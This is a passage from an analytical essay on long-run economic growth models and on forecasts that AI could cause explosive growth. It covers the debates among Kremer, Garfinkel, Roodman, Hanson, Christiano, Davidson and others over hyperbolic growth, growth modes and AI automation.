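Size has no effect on growth in this economy, but a historian with estimates only for 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before the end date could conclude that it does. All four estimates lie exactly on the hyperbola, so they form a straight line on the double logarithmic plot. Kremer's stricter test, which compares the level at one date with growth up to the next, doesn't reveal the mistake either. Growth rises tenfold each time output rises 15-fold, which fits a scale exponent of 0.85 exactly. The hyperbola implies an explosion at the end date, but output rises by just 35 per cent in the ten years before it.

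Estimates for the dates in between would help only if they were accurate. The economy with two jumps is never more than about 2.1 times as large as the hyperbola implies, and estimates of ancient output could easily be wrong by that much. The growth rates differ more clearly. Between 1,000 and 100 years before the end date, the hyperbola's growth rate rises from about 0.12 to 1.2 per cent a year, while the two-jump economy's stays at 0.3 per cent. Checking whether growth sped up within a single era is therefore the way to tell the two apart.

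### Garfinkel's case against continuous acceleration

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), published on the Effective Altruism Forum, mainly criticizes Kremer, and Garfinkel wrote nearly all of it before Roodman's model appeared. It tests the claim that, from the start of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate of the world economy tended to rise in proportion to the economy's size (B = 1 in the central equation). His alternative is that growth stepped up once, in the centuries around the industrial revolution.

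He fitted the equation to population estimates starting in 10,000 BCE, adding later observations one by one. The exponent was not significantly above zero until about 1750. With data up to 1700, its confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave longer intervals more weight, as Kremer had done, the exponent was significantly positive for most of the period. This was mainly because of a single observation, for 10,000 to 5000 BCE, which covers the first adoption of farming. Without it, the exponent was not clearly positive until around the industrial revolution.

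Including the industrial revolution in the data produces a positive exponent but doesn't help choose between the two descriptions. Garfinkel points out that a population that didn't grow at all before 1700 and then grew by 2 per cent a year would also produce an exponent significantly above zero. On his reading, Kremer's result for the full series mostly confirms that growth has increased, which nobody disputes.

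He also doubts that the early figures are strong evidence either way. He traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. A later review of long-run population data, What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), calls the approach behind all six datasets it considers "educated guess-work".

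For better evidence, Garfinkel turned to archaeology. Researchers can estimate how a region's population changed by counting dated remains, such as bones and charcoal, from each period. Most of the graphs he found show large, brief surges, which researchers often link to the start of intensive agriculture. In many graphs, the population then stays level or declines. Average growth over the few thousand years around a surge was typically about as fast as the usual estimates for 1 to 1500 CE. This fits poorly with the hyperbola, which requires clearly faster growth in the later period. But he relied on published graphs and did no statistical analysis of these data, and he puts the chance that they are nearly useless for this question at about one in three.

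World output accelerated between about 1600 and 1950. Garfinkel accepts this, but argues that a one-off transition could take several centuries and that part of the early rise had an unusual cause. Maize and potatoes from the Americas let Chinese farmers cultivate land that was poor for rice and wheat, so population surged without much new technology. He cites estimates that real income per person in China fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840.

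In an addendum to the post, he explains why he leans towards what he calls a phase transition, in which some barrier to growth fell or a new feedback began. Most of the prominent economic historians he has read describe a change of this kind. In Robert Allen's version, expanding trade raised English wages, high wages made it worthwhile to invent labour-saving machines, and England had unusually cheap coal to run them. Farming societies also got nearly all their energy from plants, by eating them, feeding them to animals or burning them, and this put a soft limit on output per person.

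The location of the industrial revolution is a further problem for Kremer's theory. A disproportionate share of the key inventions came from Britain, but if more people produce more ideas, China should have been a strong candidate, because it had something like 30 times Britain's population and was about as advanced. Differences between modern countries raise the same difficulty. South Korea's economy has at times grown perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea's because of differences in institutions rather than scale.

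These examples are stronger evidence against population as an explanation of where growth happens than against a global trend. Inventions spread, so a theory about the total number of inventors doesn't have to predict which country industrialises first. A hyperbolic model with random shocks also allows chance to have a large effect. Garfinkel notes that when Roodman restarted his fitted model in 10,000 BCE, growth took off before 1 CE in about a quarter of the simulated histories.

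### Roodman's reply and what remained in dispute

Roodman replied in the comments on Garfinkel's post, objecting mainly that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value of the exponent B. Kremer found B = 1, but any B above zero leads to an explosion, so answering the question in Garfinkel's title requires testing whether B is greater than zero. Rejecting B = 1 shows only that growth did not respond to size as strongly as Kremer thought.

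Garfinkel called this "a completely valid criticism". He had begun by testing B = 1, switched partway through to B > 0, and never fully revised the document. He then proposed as a standard that the estimated exponent should not be significantly below 0.5, given accurate population data from 5000 BCE to 1700 CE and a plausible treatment of random shocks.

His own regression gives an interval for B of −0.2 to 0.5, which rules out Kremer's value but includes both zero and many positive exponents, so it doesn't settle whether B is above zero. The evidence from before 1700 therefore doesn't support continuous acceleration, but it doesn't count strongly against it either.

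Roodman also complained that he could find no error model, meaning an account of how random errors arise, in Garfinkel's document or in Hanson's work on growth modes. Without one, a researcher can't say that one curve fits history better than another, because the error term can absorb whatever a curve misses. Roodman noted that Kremer had at least checked whether his errors were independent, a check that many wrong models would fail. Roodman's own model does have an error model, but it had failed a check of this kind. In the thread he conceded that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic", and said he would put significant weight on the possibility that all the episodes are in the past.

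Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended continuous acceleration at greater length in the same thread. He argued that a model of three eras, each with a constant growth rate, has more adjustable numbers than a hyperbola, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong. He added that it fits poorly after 1500, where the data are best and growth rose over several centuries. He thought people take separate eras seriously mainly because the agricultural and industrial revolutions are traditionally seen as sharp breaks, a view he said rests on the same kind of guesswork as the population figures. When Garfinkel listed seven ways in which farming economies differed from modern ones, Christiano answered that a long list makes a sudden jump less likely unless something made all seven change together.

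One of Christiano's calculations shows that the evidence for accelerating growth can depend on a single population estimate, the one for 1 CE. If population grew fivefold between 1 and 1700 CE, the same rate would have produced about 13,000-fold growth over the previous ten thousand years. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up at some point after farming began. But if the estimate for 1 CE is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same rate gives about 100-fold growth over the earlier period. That is plausible, and the evidence for acceleration disappears. Christiano provisionally accepted that the figure for 1 CE could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

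By the end of the thread, the two sides agreed that the early data are poor but still disagreed about what to believe without good data. Christiano and Roodman gave more weight to simplicity, and Roodman added that he knew of no compact set of equations that would produce separate eras from the state of the economy itself. Garfinkel trusted the historians more, and would be surprised if one equation with stable parameters described foragers, peasants and factory workers alike. To illustrate his doubt, he stretched Kremer's theory, unfairly as he admits, to imply that if the foragers of 10,000 BCE had been as numerous as people are today, on a larger Earth, their economies would soon have grown much faster than ours. Roodman replied that economists count institutions and culture as part of technology, and that these too may improve faster when more societies experiment and copy one another.

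Garfinkel's caution about historical detail seems right for the period before 1500, where the data that a simple equation would have to fit are mostly guesses. Christiano's side has more support after 1500, because growth then rose gradually. The separate-modes view can fit that gradual rise if it lets a transition last four centuries and follow any path, but this makes the view very hard to test.

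### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson had already tried to model growth as a series of separate eras. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) used 54 estimates of world output going back two million years, most of them from Brad De Long's series. De Long (1998) "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied output per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four to allow for goods that didn't exist then. Spread evenly over two centuries, that adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth.

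Hanson first described world output as a sum of exponentials:

Y = c₁·2^(t/d₁) + c₂·2^(t/d₂) + c₃·2^(t/d₃) + c₄·2^(t/d₄)

Hanson's model is a sum of exponential terms, each representing a part of the economy with its own constant doubling time. A fast-growing term can start too small to notice and still overtake the others, after which the whole economy grows at its rate. The fitted doubling times are 230,000 years for hunting, 860 for farming, 58 for a phase that Hanson found hard to interpret, and 15 for industry. The third term became the largest in 1730 and the fourth in 1903. The sum's average error was 1.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. The sum had an advantage in this comparison, though, because it has eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has three.

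The 58-year term is there because the industrial revolution was too gradual for a simple switch from farming to industry. When Hanson left one of the four terms out, the fit became visibly much worse. He therefore tried a second way of combining an old sector x with a new sector y:

Y = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a = 1, this is an ordinary sum. A larger a makes the switch more sudden, and a value near zero makes it very slow. Hanson preferred this version, in which three modes are enough, with doubling times of 224,000 years for hunting, 909 for farming and 6.3 for industry. He estimated a at 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and at 0.094 for the arrival of industry, which complemented farming.

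To forecast the next mode, he assumed that it would differ from industry about as much as earlier modes had differed from their predecessors. Farming output doubled 246 times as fast as hunting output, and industrial output doubles 144 times as fast as farming output. For a third comparison, he used the size of the largest animal brains before the human economy began, which doubled about every 34 million years. Hunting output doubled about 152 times as fast. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three factors gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks for the next mode. The often-quoted figure of about two weeks or less comes from this calculation.

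These numbers are misleadingly close because they all start from the same 6.3 years. The sum of exponentials, fitted to the same data with nearly the same accuracy, gives anything from 0.05 years (18 days) to 4 years. Hanson's forecasts also changed with his models. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a 1998 message to a mailing list, he gave a range of one month to four years.

World output has never doubled in 6.3 years, which would require growth of about 11 per cent a year. In Hanson's preferred version, industry is still taking over from farming and reaches the halfway point in 2020, when the growth rate is the average of the two sectors' rates, or about 5.5 per cent. Actual growth in the 2010s was 3.6 per cent, and De Long's allowance for new goods would make up only part of the difference. If industry's doubling time is instead set at 19 years, the time the latest doubling took, industry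 is only about 48 times as fast as farming. Another 48-fold increase in speed would give a doubling time of about five months, which would still be extraordinary but is ten times as long as Hanson's figure.

Hanson's dates for the next transition are even less stable. His preferred model puts it in 1976 or 1996 if the industrial era ends after as much growth as earlier human eras. Industry had already exceeded that amount of growth when he revised the paper, so both dates had passed. Counting only the industrial sector's own growth after it becomes dominant moves the dates to 2067 and 2075. The sum of exponentials gives 1963, 2032 and 2066, and the comparison with animal brains gives dates from 2072 to 2162, depending on the version. When Hanson refitted the preferred model with data only up to 1900, the industrial doubling time hardly changed, but industry's halfway point moved from 2020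 to about 2060. He concluded that the model was less reliable about timing than about growth rates.

In a later restatement, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson expected a new growth mode within about seven more doublings of the industrial economy, which he equated with seventy years. At 19 years per doubling, seven doublings take about 130 years, so much of that period would fall after 2100.

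### A fallback for the argument

A regular sequence of growth modes can resemble a hyperbola. In the example with two jumps, the points lined up because each era was a tenth as long as the one before and had ten times the growth rate. If that pattern continued, the next era would last nine years and the one after it less than eleven months, and infinitely many eras would fit before the end date. Roodman makes this point about Hanson's method, which would lead to a singularity if applied to one revolution after another. He also finds the theory behind it odd because, taken literally, a sum of exponentials means that the growth processes behind farming and industry were already under way two million years ago and only recently became large enough to notice.

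Karnofsky's fallback argument relies on this resemblance. He writes on Cold Takes that if better data showed that growth came in separate modes, Roodman's projection would need to be replaced, but his best guess is that a good replacement would still show a substantial chance of explosive growth this century. He offers Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable guess, though he notes that there are no very strong reasons to expect growth modes to follow any pattern. The theoretical case from full automation would still hold, but he grants that the overall argument would be somewhat weaker.

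The fallback does answer sceptics who dismiss transformative AI because growth has always been steady. They are mistaken on either description, since even the one with separate growth modes includes two past jumps in the growth rate. Christiano took much the same view of the whole dispute. He thought the historical record supports a "maybe, maybe not" on whether an acceleration is imminent, and that this is already a large change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past.

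Garfinkel also accepts much of this. If the growth rate has jumped twice, he thinks the chance of at least one more jump should be above 50 per cent, depending on one's starting assumptions. But that estimate covers jumps of any size at any time, including one in the year 3000 or one that only doubled the growth rate. Forecasting explosive growth by 2100 also requires knowing how long the wait between jumps typically is and how large they typically are, and two transitions provide very little information about either. The forecast also changes a great deal depending on whether the wait is measured in years or in doublings of output.

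Hanson's conclusion became more guarded, and in the abstract of his December 2000 version he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. Extending the data back to animal brain size adds a third transition, but he acknowledges that brain size isn't directly comparable with world output. Without it, the only transitions are the arrivals of farming and industry.

Growth within an era may not even be steady. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence across countries and periods that total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it) rises by similar absolute amounts each year, so its percentage growth rate falls as its level rises. If the central equation were applied to productivity, this would be an exponent of −1. Anton Howes, an economic historian, described a similar process for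 individual improvements in the thread under Garfinkel's post. Each improvement, such as replacing ploughs with tractors, brings large gains at first and then runs out, so growth continues only if new improvements keep arriving. If eras behave like this too, growth in the industrial era could slow for a long time without a new era replacing it.

Farming and industry each had particular causes, and neither began because the economy had doubled a certain number of times. If growth came in separate modes, a forecast of a new one this century has to identify something that could change production as deeply as domesticated crops or fossil fuels did. AI might do that, but we can't establish it by counting past transitions.

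## What a forecast of infinite output can mean

Roodman's model predicts infinite output in 2047, which is impossible. A sceptic could reject the model for that reason alone, without looking at any data. Roodman accepts that output will never be infinite, but he argues that a model can fail at extreme values and still describe ordinary ones well.

The objection, applied strictly, would also rule out steady growth, since Karnofsky's calculation shows that even 2 per cent a year eventually becomes impossible. A forecast of infinite output reaches impossible levels sooner. Roodman quotes the economist Robert Solow's joke that it is one thing for a quantity to exceed any bound eventually, and another for it to do so "before Christmas".

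### Infinity as the sign of a change

Roodman's defence draws on *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* by Johansen and Sornette (2001), who fitted similar curves to world population, world output and six stock-market indices. They put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. Since a finite Earth can't hold an infinite population, they interpret the singularity as a sign of an abrupt regime change, like a change of phase in a material.

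One example is Euler's disk, a coin spinning on a table as it settles. In the idealised equations, the coin turns infinitely many times before it comes to rest. A real coin turns faster and faster until friction with the air and the table abruptly stops it. The equations describe most of the motion well, and the time at which they predict infinitely fast turning is roughly when the real coin stops.

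The example answers the sceptic's objection but gives little support to a forecast of explosive growth, because the coin stops. Johansen and Sornette interpret the slowdown in population growth in the same way. Growth peaked around 1970, about 80 years before their predicted date. They regard this as a rounding-off of the singularity and conclude that humanity may already have entered the transition. If both faster and slower growth can be signs of an approaching singularity, the claim that one is approaching is very hard to test.

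Von Foerster's 1960 forecast that population would become infinite in 2026 is one test of this interpretation. Someone who took it as a warning of change would have been right, because population growth peaked in 1968. But nothing in the curve indicated that the change would be a slowdown, or that it would begin 58 years before the predicted date.

A forecast of explosive growth depends on how fast the economy could grow before the equation stops working. In Roodman's series, the fastest decade since 1950 averaged 5 per cent a year, so there is no evidence that the equation holds at 30 per cent. It could describe all of history well and still fail long before growth became explosive. With his exponent of 0.552 and the recent growth rate of 3.65 per cent, output would have to rise about 45-fold before growth reached 30 per cent. Starting from the 6.5 per cent that the 2047 date requires, output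 would have to rise about 16-fold.

### Delays in the spread of innovations

Roodman discusses three things his model leaves out that might matter more as growth speeds up. The first is that innovations come in separate steps and take time to spread. His equation treats growth as a continuous stream of tiny improvements that take effect everywhere at once. He suggests this simplification may be accurate enough when growth is 1 per cent a year, but perhaps not when it is 1 per cent an hour.

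The table shows how delays change the earlier worked example, in which B = 1 and output starts at 100 and initially grows by 2 per cent a year. In one delayed version, the increase over each year depends only on output at the start of that year. In the other, the increase over each decade depends only on output at the start of that decade.

| Years from the start | No delay | One-year steps | Ten-year steps |
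|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 167 | 164 | 149 |
| 40 | 500 | 437 | 268 |
| 50 | infinite | 1,813 | 411 |
| 60 | – | about 10³⁸ | 749 |

Delays keep output finite in both economies and can postpone explosive growth by decades, but they don't prevent it, because growth keeps accelerating. With one-year steps, the economy grows by 36 per cent in the year after the original explosion date, and its output is enormous ten years after that date. Ten-year steps have a larger effect, and growth takes about 80 years to reach 30 per cent a year, compared with 47 years without delays.

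### Changes in saving and investment

The second omission is that people may change how much they save and what they invest in. Roodman notes that no one in his model foresees or responds to radically new circumstances. He thinks fixed rules for saving and investment do little harm in a model that settles into steady growth, but are more of a problem in one that diverges.

In the central equation, the constant s combines the share of output that people reinvest with the growth that each unit of investment produces. A single change in s changes the date of the explosion but does not prevent it. Halving s, for example, doubles the time remaining.

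A continuing decline in s could have a much larger effect. If s fell by about 32 per cent every time output doubled, the fall would cancel an exponent of 0.552, and growth would be exponential. A fall of 20 per cent per doubling would leave an exponent of about 0.23, so growth would still accelerate towards infinity, though much more slowly. Changes in behaviour that are large enough, and that continue as the economy grows, can therefore remove the acceleration as well as the forecast of infinite output.

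The fall in birth rates is a precedent for a change in behaviour that slows growth, because it reduced the share of extra output that went into creating more people. The prospect of very fast growth might instead persuade people to invest more. A higher investment share could bring the date forward, but it couldn't keep accelerating growth indefinitely, because people can't reinvest more than the whole of output.

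### Limits on energy and resources

The third omission is the usable energy that production depends on, which comes from the sun and the Earth's interior. Roodman cites the economists Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and Herman Daly, who emphasised this dependence. Standard growth models let factories and workers produce output without using anything up, which is all but impossible in physics. Roodman allows that physics sets no strict limit on the value of output, because value depends on what people want, but he considers the possibility of unlimited value academic.

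A ceiling on output would rule out infinite output, but its effect on the acceleration depends on how high it is. If output could never exceed ten times its present level, the equation would give growth of at most about 13 per cent a year, and growth would probably slow before output reached the ceiling. A ceiling at a thousand times present output would still allow explosive growth. Roodman does not estimate where the ceiling is, so he rules out infinite output but does not settle whether explosive growth is physically possible.

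Adding a fixed stock of natural resources to a growth model isn't enough to limit output. In Roodman's main simulation the stock never changes, and output still explodes because better technology can make up for scarce resources without limit. He got a different result only when he let growth use up the resources.

### A simulation that ends in collapse

The simulation has five inputs: technology (A), capital (K), population (P), education and skills (H), and natural resources (R). By resources, Roodman means the whole natural endowment, such as all the oil in the ground and not just proven reserves. Output is:

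Y = A·K^0.3·P^0.3·H^0.3·R^0.1

He starts population and resources at 1 and the other three inputs at 0.03117. With resources fixed, the economy is nearly static for centuries and then explodes around 1800, a date he obtained by choosing suitable starting values. In the second version, resources change every year according to:

change in R = 0.001·R − 0.01·Y

The stock of resources grows by 0.1 per cent a year on its own, while production uses up an amount equal to 1 per cent of output. The stock therefore grows overall as long as output is less than a tenth of the stock. At the start, output is about 0.4 per cent of the stock, so production uses up about 4 per cent of what nature adds.

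Resources therefore become more plentiful for a long time. This speeds up growth, and the take-off comes about a thousand years earlier than in the first version. Output then grows so quickly that resources run out, and output falls to zero.

The collapse is sudden because resources have an exponent of only 0.1. If 90 per cent of them disappeared and nothing else changed, output would fall by about 21 per cent, so production would keep using up the rest almost as fast as before. Output falls to zero only when the stock is nearly gone. In a real economy, rising prices would probably lead people to use less of a scarce resource or find a substitute. Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic, partly because the model leaves out responses like these.

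The simulation shows that a model with accelerating growth need not predict infinite output, so the infinity in simpler versions is no reason to reject every model of this kind. But it doesn't show that collapse is likely. Roodman bases several of the other settings on data, such as the 2.5 per cent of output that goes to research, but he gives no source for the two rates that govern resources. He also didn't fit the simulation to economic history, so it provides no date or probability for a collapse.

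### An unstable economy

Roodman concludes more generally from these exercises that the human system is unstable. World output, he writes, might someday "spike or plunge or follow a complicated path in between". An economy is unstable if small differences grow over time instead of fading. When he lowered the starting value in the version with fixed resources from 0.03117 to 0.03107, about 0.3 per cent, the economy declined and never took off.

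The equation Roodman fitted to world output has a similar tipping point. Below it, depreciation outweighs new investment and the economy tends to shrink, while above it the economy tends to explode. In his preferred fit, he estimates the tipping point at about $69 million of output. The estimate is very imprecise, but output in 2019 was about a million times higher, which helps explain why the model gives such a tiny probability that output will never explode.

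Taken literally, the fitted model does not imply that the economy might now collapse or stall. The possibility of collapse comes from the separate simulation with depleting resources, and the possibility of a stall comes from the slowdown since 1960 and doubts about whether the equation still applies. Roodman's broad conclusion is more believable than the 2047 date because it relies less on the fitted equation, but this also means that the equation's close fit to the data isn't strong evidence for the conclusion.

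Models of this kind may also exaggerate instability. Their rules for investment and resource use stay fixed however extreme conditions become, whereas people react to shortages and dangers. Those reactions can come too late or make matters worse, but a model that mostly leaves them out can't show how unstable the real economy is.

### From instability to AI

If the economy is unstable, we have less reason to assume that growth will stay near its recent rate for the rest of the century. That helps the argument for transformative AI, because a forecast of rapid change no longer conflicts with a law of steady growth. But output is the only variable in Roodman's equation, so the same output figures would give the same explosion date in a world without computers.

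Roodman, writing in 2020, based his reasons for singling out AI on the technology rather than the growth data. Computers carry out basic operations about a million times faster than brains, and researchers were getting better at making them work like brains. Machines could already match or surpass what evolution had produced in movement, flight and calculation. They could not yet make and carry out plans in complex environments as well as people, but Roodman thought they might one day do so. He also says future economic accounts may include the welfare of artificial minds, in which case part of the growth would come from a change in what counts as output.

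The same instability supports forecasts of catastrophe. Roodman lists climate change, nuclear winter and an engineered pandemic among the most likely causes of a large downward shock, because human-caused disasters can unfold within decades. Any of them could delay or prevent transformative AI. Evidence of instability therefore raises the probability of transformative AI only if it adds more to the chance of an AI-driven upswing than to the chance of such setbacks. We can't determine this from the equation, because it includes neither AI nor any of these dangers.

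AI could also cause a collapse. This would count as transformative under the broad definition but not under Cotra's, which requires very fast growth. Instability is therefore more direct support for Karnofsky's claim that this century could be exceptionally important than for a forecast of explosive growth.

People who agree that growth is accelerating can imagine very different futures. Johansen and Sornette considered a severe recession on a damaged planet, a smooth transition to an ecologically sustainable economy, and a society that values knowledge and art over material wealth. They also thought that colonising other planets might restart accelerating growth and lead to another singularity centuries later. None of their scenarios involves AI, although their date for the singularity is only five years later than Roodman's.

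## The causal account: ideas, population and AI

Roodman's equation relates growth to the size of the economy but leaves out what makes larger economies grow faster. He illustrates the danger of this omission with a forecast from the early months of the coronavirus pandemic. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation took the rise and fall of the epidemic in Wuhan and Italy, fitted the first part of that curve to American data and projected it forward. Critics called this curve-fitting because the forecast did not model how the virus spread from person to person.

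A descriptive curve only summarises what has happened, while a causal model also includes what keeps the process going, so a forecaster can use it to work out what would stop it. If Americans had behaved differently from Italians, a forecaster could have adjusted for it with a model of transmission but not with the curve borrowed from Italy.

Roodman answers that his equation is more than a fitted curve because it is a special case of widely taught growth models. That is true, but a theory supports a forecast only while its assumptions hold. Kremer derived his version by assuming that extra output leads to extra people, which stopped being true in rich countries more than a century ago. If that link drove the acceleration, the curve describes a process that has ended, and its good fit to the past is no reason to extend it to 2047. But if something restored the link, growth could speed up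 again, even after a century of steady growth. The argument therefore depends on what caused the acceleration and whether AI could bring that cause back.

### How ideas speed up growth

Any number of farmers can use a better method of ploughing at the same time, even though only one can plough a given field. The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this property of ideas in 1990. One of his examples of better instructions for using the same material is iron oxide, which people once used only as a pigment and later put on plastic tape to make video recordings.

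If someone builds an exact copy of every factory and staffs the copies with equally skilled workers, output doubles without new ideas, because the copies can use the existing designs. If better designs also make every factory twice as productive, output quadruples. Doubling all the inputs, including technology, therefore more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns.

Roodman shows how this leads to acceleration in an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, human capital (education and skills) and technology. Together, these inputs produce one unit of output a year. Over a generation, each unit of annual output adds one unit to every input. The table extends his example by a generation and adds a version in which technology never improves.

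| Generation | Units of each input | Output | Output if technology stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

In the first generation, doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. That output adds four units to each input, including technology, which triples them from 2 to 6 and multiplies output by nine. In the next generation, the inputs grow sevenfold and output grows 49-fold. If technology stays at 1, reinvestment still doubles output every generation, but this is exponential growth, and growth accelerates only if technology improves too.

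Every input in the example, including labour, grows with output. Economists call such inputs accumulable. When labour is accumulable, more ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. Roodman examined this loop in a general model with any number of inputs and found that steady growth essentially never occurs if all of them are accumulable. Growth rates typically either rise towards infinity or fall until the inputs are shrinking at the rate they wear out.

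Some evidence for the loop comes from regions that had no contact with one another after about 8000 BCE. Kremer compared Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island, all of which started with hunter-gatherers. Davidson reports that their levels of technology in 1500 CE ranked in the same order as their initial populations. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 120. But the regions also differed in area, climate and native species, so population may not be the reason, and Davidson lists other explanations as a topic for further research. Modern countries can't be compared in the same way because they share ideas. Belgium grows mostly through inventions made elsewhere, so the loop doesn't imply that large countries should grow faster than small ones.

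### How Solow's model avoids the explosion

Robert Solow's growth model from the 1950s has much the same inputs but predicts steady growth. People reinvest part of output in capital, while labour and technology grow at fixed rates that the economist chooses. Extra capital on its own has diminishing returns. Davidson's example is a world that keeps making more laptops, which raise output until there is nobody left to use them. Growth therefore settles at a rate that depends on how fast labour and technology grow. If a 1 per cent increase in capital raises output by 0.3 per cent, and labour and technology each grow by 1 per cent a year, output eventually grows by about 2.4 per cent a year, however large the economy becomes.

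Roodman points out that Solow in effect built steady growth into his model. This assumption fitted the record of industrial countries and let him leave the causes of technological progress for later research. But taken literally, it implies that a society's wealth has no effect on how fast its technology improves, though richer societies spend more on research.

Davidson looked for models that explain steady growth without assuming it. In most of them, growth is steady only if some parameter has one exact value, and the slightest change makes growth rise towards infinity or fall towards zero. In one exception, by the economist Pietro Peretto, new firms spread research effort more thinly and appear at just the rate needed to keep growth steady. Davidson doubts this model, partly because it implies that the number of firms should grow faster than the population and that output would become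 infinite if governments banned new firms.

Davidson prefers the economist Charles Jones's explanation, in which ideas become harder to find but the number of researchers grows quickly enough to compensate. He thinks it about 75 per cent likely that models of this kind explain the steady growth of the past century. They also imply that growth will slow as population growth does, so without AI he expects growth to fall below 2 per cent. Huang, in *The Postwar Growth Slowdown and the Path of Economic Development*, reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which economies stagnate, take off, go through the demographic transition and then slow down. In this model, even the richest countries have not yet reached a steady growth rate, and their growth could fall further.

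### When harder ideas stop the acceleration

Research has become much less productive. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that the United States needs ever more research effort to keep technology improving at the same rate. This weakens the loop but doesn't necessarily stop it, because a growing economy can also pay for more research. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give the condition for growth to accelerate:

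β + λ/φ > 1

Here β is the percentage by which output rises when every accumulable input except technology rises by 1 per cent. λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and φ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Their ratio, λ/φ, is the long-run growth in technology for each 1 per cent of growth in research effort. The ratio is about 0.32 in Bloom's data, so if research effort grew by 10 per cent a year, technology would improve by about 3.2 per cent a year.

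The next table applies the condition to three situations. It uses the exponents from Roodman's simulation, 0.3 each for capital, population and skills.

| Situation | Inputs that grow with output | β | β + 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demographic transition | capital, skills, people | 0.9 | 1.22 |
| Since the demographic transition | capital, skills | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| AI can replace workers | capital, skills, AI systems | 0.9 | 1.22 |

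This is essentially Davidson's account of the past and of what AI might do. Until about 1880, growth accelerated because more output led to more people. Families in rich countries then had fewer children as they became richer, so extra output raised incomes instead of population. The sum fell below 1, and growth at the frontier settled near a constant rate. If AI systems could do the work of people, more output would again mean more labour and the sum would rise above 1.

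The sum in the middle row is close enough to 1 that the result depends heavily on the return to research. In his simulation, Roodman assumes that research is easier, with a return of about 0.67. With that value, the sum would be about 1.27 even if population never changed, and growth would keep accelerating. So the demographic transition can explain the end of the acceleration only if ideas had also become fairly hard to find. Davidson considers the transition the crucial factor because, in the models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating throughout the twentieth century if population had still risen with output. The condition also assumes that money alone is enough to expand research. If research also needs people, a population that no longer grows with output holds back both ideas and production, which strengthens Davidson's explanation.

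The AI case has more room for error. Under the equivalent condition in Roodman's paper, with β at 0.9, the return to research only needs to exceed 0.1, and he calculates a return of about 0.25 from Bloom's data. But the return could keep falling. *Is Growth Additive?* gives some reason to expect this, since the 2026 paper found that productivity rises by similar absolute amounts each year. If research effort grows at a constant percentage rate while productivity rises by constant amounts, each extra percentage point of effort adds less and less to technology's growth rate.

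### Davidson's three arguments

Davidson first argues that AI could restore the ideas feedback loop. He imagines Google announcing a robot that can do any human worker's job at lower cost. Companies could then use their profits to buy more robot workers, some of which would do research. The last time labour grew with output, growth accelerated, so by default he expects it would accelerate again.

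The robots would have to work in both research and production. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017) describe an economy in which machines do all the research but people still make the goods. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, growth in that economy slows down. Davidson replies that automated researchers would probably work out how to automate production, since that is a research task too.

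His second argument uses the standard models of growth since 1900 and doesn't depend on the ideas loop. In these models, capital has diminishing returns because each new machine needs workers. If machines could replace the workers, this limit would disappear, and society could invest in both factories and the AI systems to run them. Output could then grow very quickly even if technology stopped improving.

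Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how cheap AI would have to be for this to happen. Open Philanthropy funded their paper, and Davidson commented on it, so it isn't a fully independent check. In their model, output grows by more than 30 per cent a year if the following condition holds, where s is the share of output that people invest:

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Erdil and Besiroglu assume that software could match the efficiency of the human brain, which they take to perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the hardware prices they used, an AI worker would then cost about $15,000, and people would need to invest about 20 per cent of output, which is normal for a Western country. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and people would have to invest everything they produce. But they also estimate that the price of computing halves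 about every two and a half years, which would offset a tenfold difference in a little over eight years. In estimating the required investment, they leave out robot bodies and assume that equipment hardly wears out. If equipment lost 30 per cent of its value a year, the required investment would double to 40 per cent of output, a rate that some East Asian countries have reached.

The third argument, from ignorance, is that economists can't fully explain past rises in growth, so they can't rule out another. Growth has already risen tenfold twice, and Davidson treats this as a precedent for a third such increase. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's report, the economist Benjamin Jones objects that these ratios depend on the starting rate, which nobody knows well. If ancient growth was zero, the proportional increase was infinite, yet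 nobody would conclude that infinite growth is possible. He argues that the record reliably shows only that growth can rise by 3 percentage points.

Davidson accepts part of this criticism, but replies that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out growth of 3 per cent. His reply shows that growth of 30 per cent isn't impossible just because it is unprecedented. But the argument from ignorance can't support more than a modest probability of such growth.

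Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth this century at 10 per cent or more. He multiplies a chance of more than 30 per cent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than a third that it then causes explosive growth. In an appendix, he gives an overall estimate of about 30 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about 50 per cent, but warn against placing much confidence in that figure.

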